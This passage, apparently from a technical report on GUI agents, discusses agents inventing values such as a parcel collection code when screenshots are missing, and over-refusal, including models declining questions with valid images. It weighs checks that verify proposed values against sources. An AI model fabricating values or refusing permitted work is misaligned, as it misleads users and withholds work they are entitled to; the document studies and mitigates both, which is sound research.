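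Suppose the agent proposes the invented code 730155. The instruction doesn't contain it, the summary has only "opened the message with the code", and the screenshots from steps 8 to 12 don't show it. The software blocks the action and the agent reopens the message. It reads 481906, writes a note, returns to the form and proposes the new code, which now passes. The table shows how a plain search would handle other cases:

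| Proposed value | Where it appears | Result of a plain search |
|---|---|---|
| 481906, the correct code | In a note | Correctly allowed |
| 620417, the order number | On the form | Wrongly allowed |
| 489106, a miscopied code | In a note | Wrongly allowed |
| 481906, after the courier has replaced it | In a note | Wrongly allowed |
| 25,514.25, the correct total of two shareholdings | Nowhere | Wrongly blocked |

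A random guess would seldom pass the check. If the context contains 20 different six-digit numbers, a uniformly random code has a 1 in 50,000 chance of matching one. But agents also copy text from the current screen, as with the invented web address, so the check should compare labels as well as digits. The order number then fails because the label beside it isn't "collection code". Prices are harder to check, since 9.99 may appear beside several subscriptions.

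Ma and colleagues' results suggest that finding a matching value in the record is not enough to verify it. They gave four judges 59 wrong values that occurred somewhere in the full record, along with the surrounding text, and three of the judges accepted between 28 and 49 of them. Their remedy, DEREF, has a separate model read the full record and write down the expected value and its source before seeing the agent's proposal. In the controlled test with the hidden source, this raised every judge's AUROC to at least 0.98. In the parcel example, the model would write "481906, courier's message, step 3", and software could then compare the digits with the agent's proposal. DEREF used text records, so a GUI version would first have to read the stored screenshots correctly.

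The agent's notes need their own check. If the model writes "the code is 730155" in its reasoning at step 11, and a search at step 12 counts unchecked text, the invented code will pass. To prevent this, the software can check each note against the screen when the agent writes it, and later searches should count only notes that passed. At step 3 the message is still on the screen, so a note that wrongly gives the code as 489106 fails and the agent can correct it. This check doesn't help with codes that go out of date after the note is written.

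For a calculated value, the agent can supply its formula. The correct total in the MemGUI-Bench share task was

$$50 \times 169.92 + 75 \times 226.91 = 25{,}514.25$$

The software looks for both prices and does the arithmetic itself. It would catch UI-TARS-1.5-7B's wrong Apple price, 143.92, if that number appeared nowhere in its sources. It wouldn't detect the error if the agent swapped the two quantities, because all four numbers would still have sources.

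The check needs exceptions for default values and free text, since a form may correctly use today's date and a thank-you message has no source to copy. It also depends on reading the screen accurately. If text-recognition software reads each digit correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it reads a whole six-digit code correctly only about 94% of the time. The check would then block about 6% of the correct codes it has to find on a screen. Where an app supplies its text directly, the check should use that text instead.

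### Notices that an image is gone

A simpler measure is to replace the screenshot with a line such as "image removed". No published test seems to show whether such a notice makes an agent decline to answer or go back to the screen. The GPT-5.1 experiment combined its notice with an instruction to guess, so its results don't isolate the notice's effect.

The wording of a prompt can have large effects. Ahmed and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline when the image didn't support an answer. Mirages fell from 44.7% to 7.0%, but the model also declined 38.0% of questions with their real images. When told to decide first whether the image supported the question, it produced mirages only 0.8% of the time but declined 71.4% of questions with their real images. Telling it to answer directly doubled mirages from the original 44.7% to 89.9%. In a version trained with TIDE, the same instruction raised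 mirages only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

The instruction to rely on visual evidence lowered the rate to 31.2% in this trial, although it had raised mirage rates to 90% or more for most models in Phantom-0. The difference may be because the model in this trial always received an image, even if it was black or wrong. Results from questions without images may therefore not predict the effect of a notice in an agent's context.

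A useful experiment would run the same agent with no notice, with "image removed", and with "image removed: courier's message, step 3". The last version tells the agent where to look for the missing information. The researchers would count how often the agent invents a code, returns to the message or asks for help. They should also include runs in which a correct note is still in context, because a notice that makes the agent distrust its own notes would do harm.

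### When stopping is worth the cost

With all of these methods, fewer invented values means more unnecessary stops. TIDE's figures for wrong images of the same kind give a rough idea of this tradeoff, assuming they apply to an agent. Suppose an agent needs a value 1,000 times, and the evidence is missing in 100 of those cases. The seed 0 version would invent about 35 values and stop unnecessarily about 32 times. Seed 2 would invent about 16 values and stop unnecessarily about 225 times, which is about ten extra stops for each invented value avoided.

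If the evidence were missing half the time, the cautious model would make only about 1.1 extra stops for each invented value it avoided. A developer therefore needs to know how often facts go missing before choosing a version. Good notes make missing facts rarer, so a cautious model is harder to justify when the notes are good.

The harm from a wrong value or an unnecessary stop also depends on the action. The confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues derived for grading, $L/(1 + L)$, applies here too if $L$ is the harm from acting on a wrong value divided by the harm from stopping when the value was right. If a wrong search filter does about as much harm as an unnecessary stop, the threshold is 50%. For an irreversible payment, $L$ might be 1,000, which raises the threshold to 99.9% and rules out even the 95% guess at the subscription price.

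Developers can adjust a trained model's caution without retraining it. Ahmed and colleagues did this by changing the score of the first token of the declining sentence. In one version, this cut false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised the mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%. On wrong images of the same kind, the mirage rate was still 27.0%. An agent's software could vary the setting by action, using a stricter one before a payment than for a search.

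The strict check should come before any step the agent cannot undo. Text in an ordinary field does no harm until the agent presses "submit", so the software could delay the check until just before then. Some code fields submit automatically after the sixth digit, so the check has to come before the agent types the first one.

Stopping is also less disruptive when the agent can recover alone. If a code is wrongly blocked, the parcel agent may need a few extra steps to reopen the message, whereas asking the user could delay the collection for hours. This matters especially for models like GPT-6 Astra, which often declined without viewing an image in the satellite tests. More training to decline could make them do this more often, while a check that sends the agent back to the source would not.
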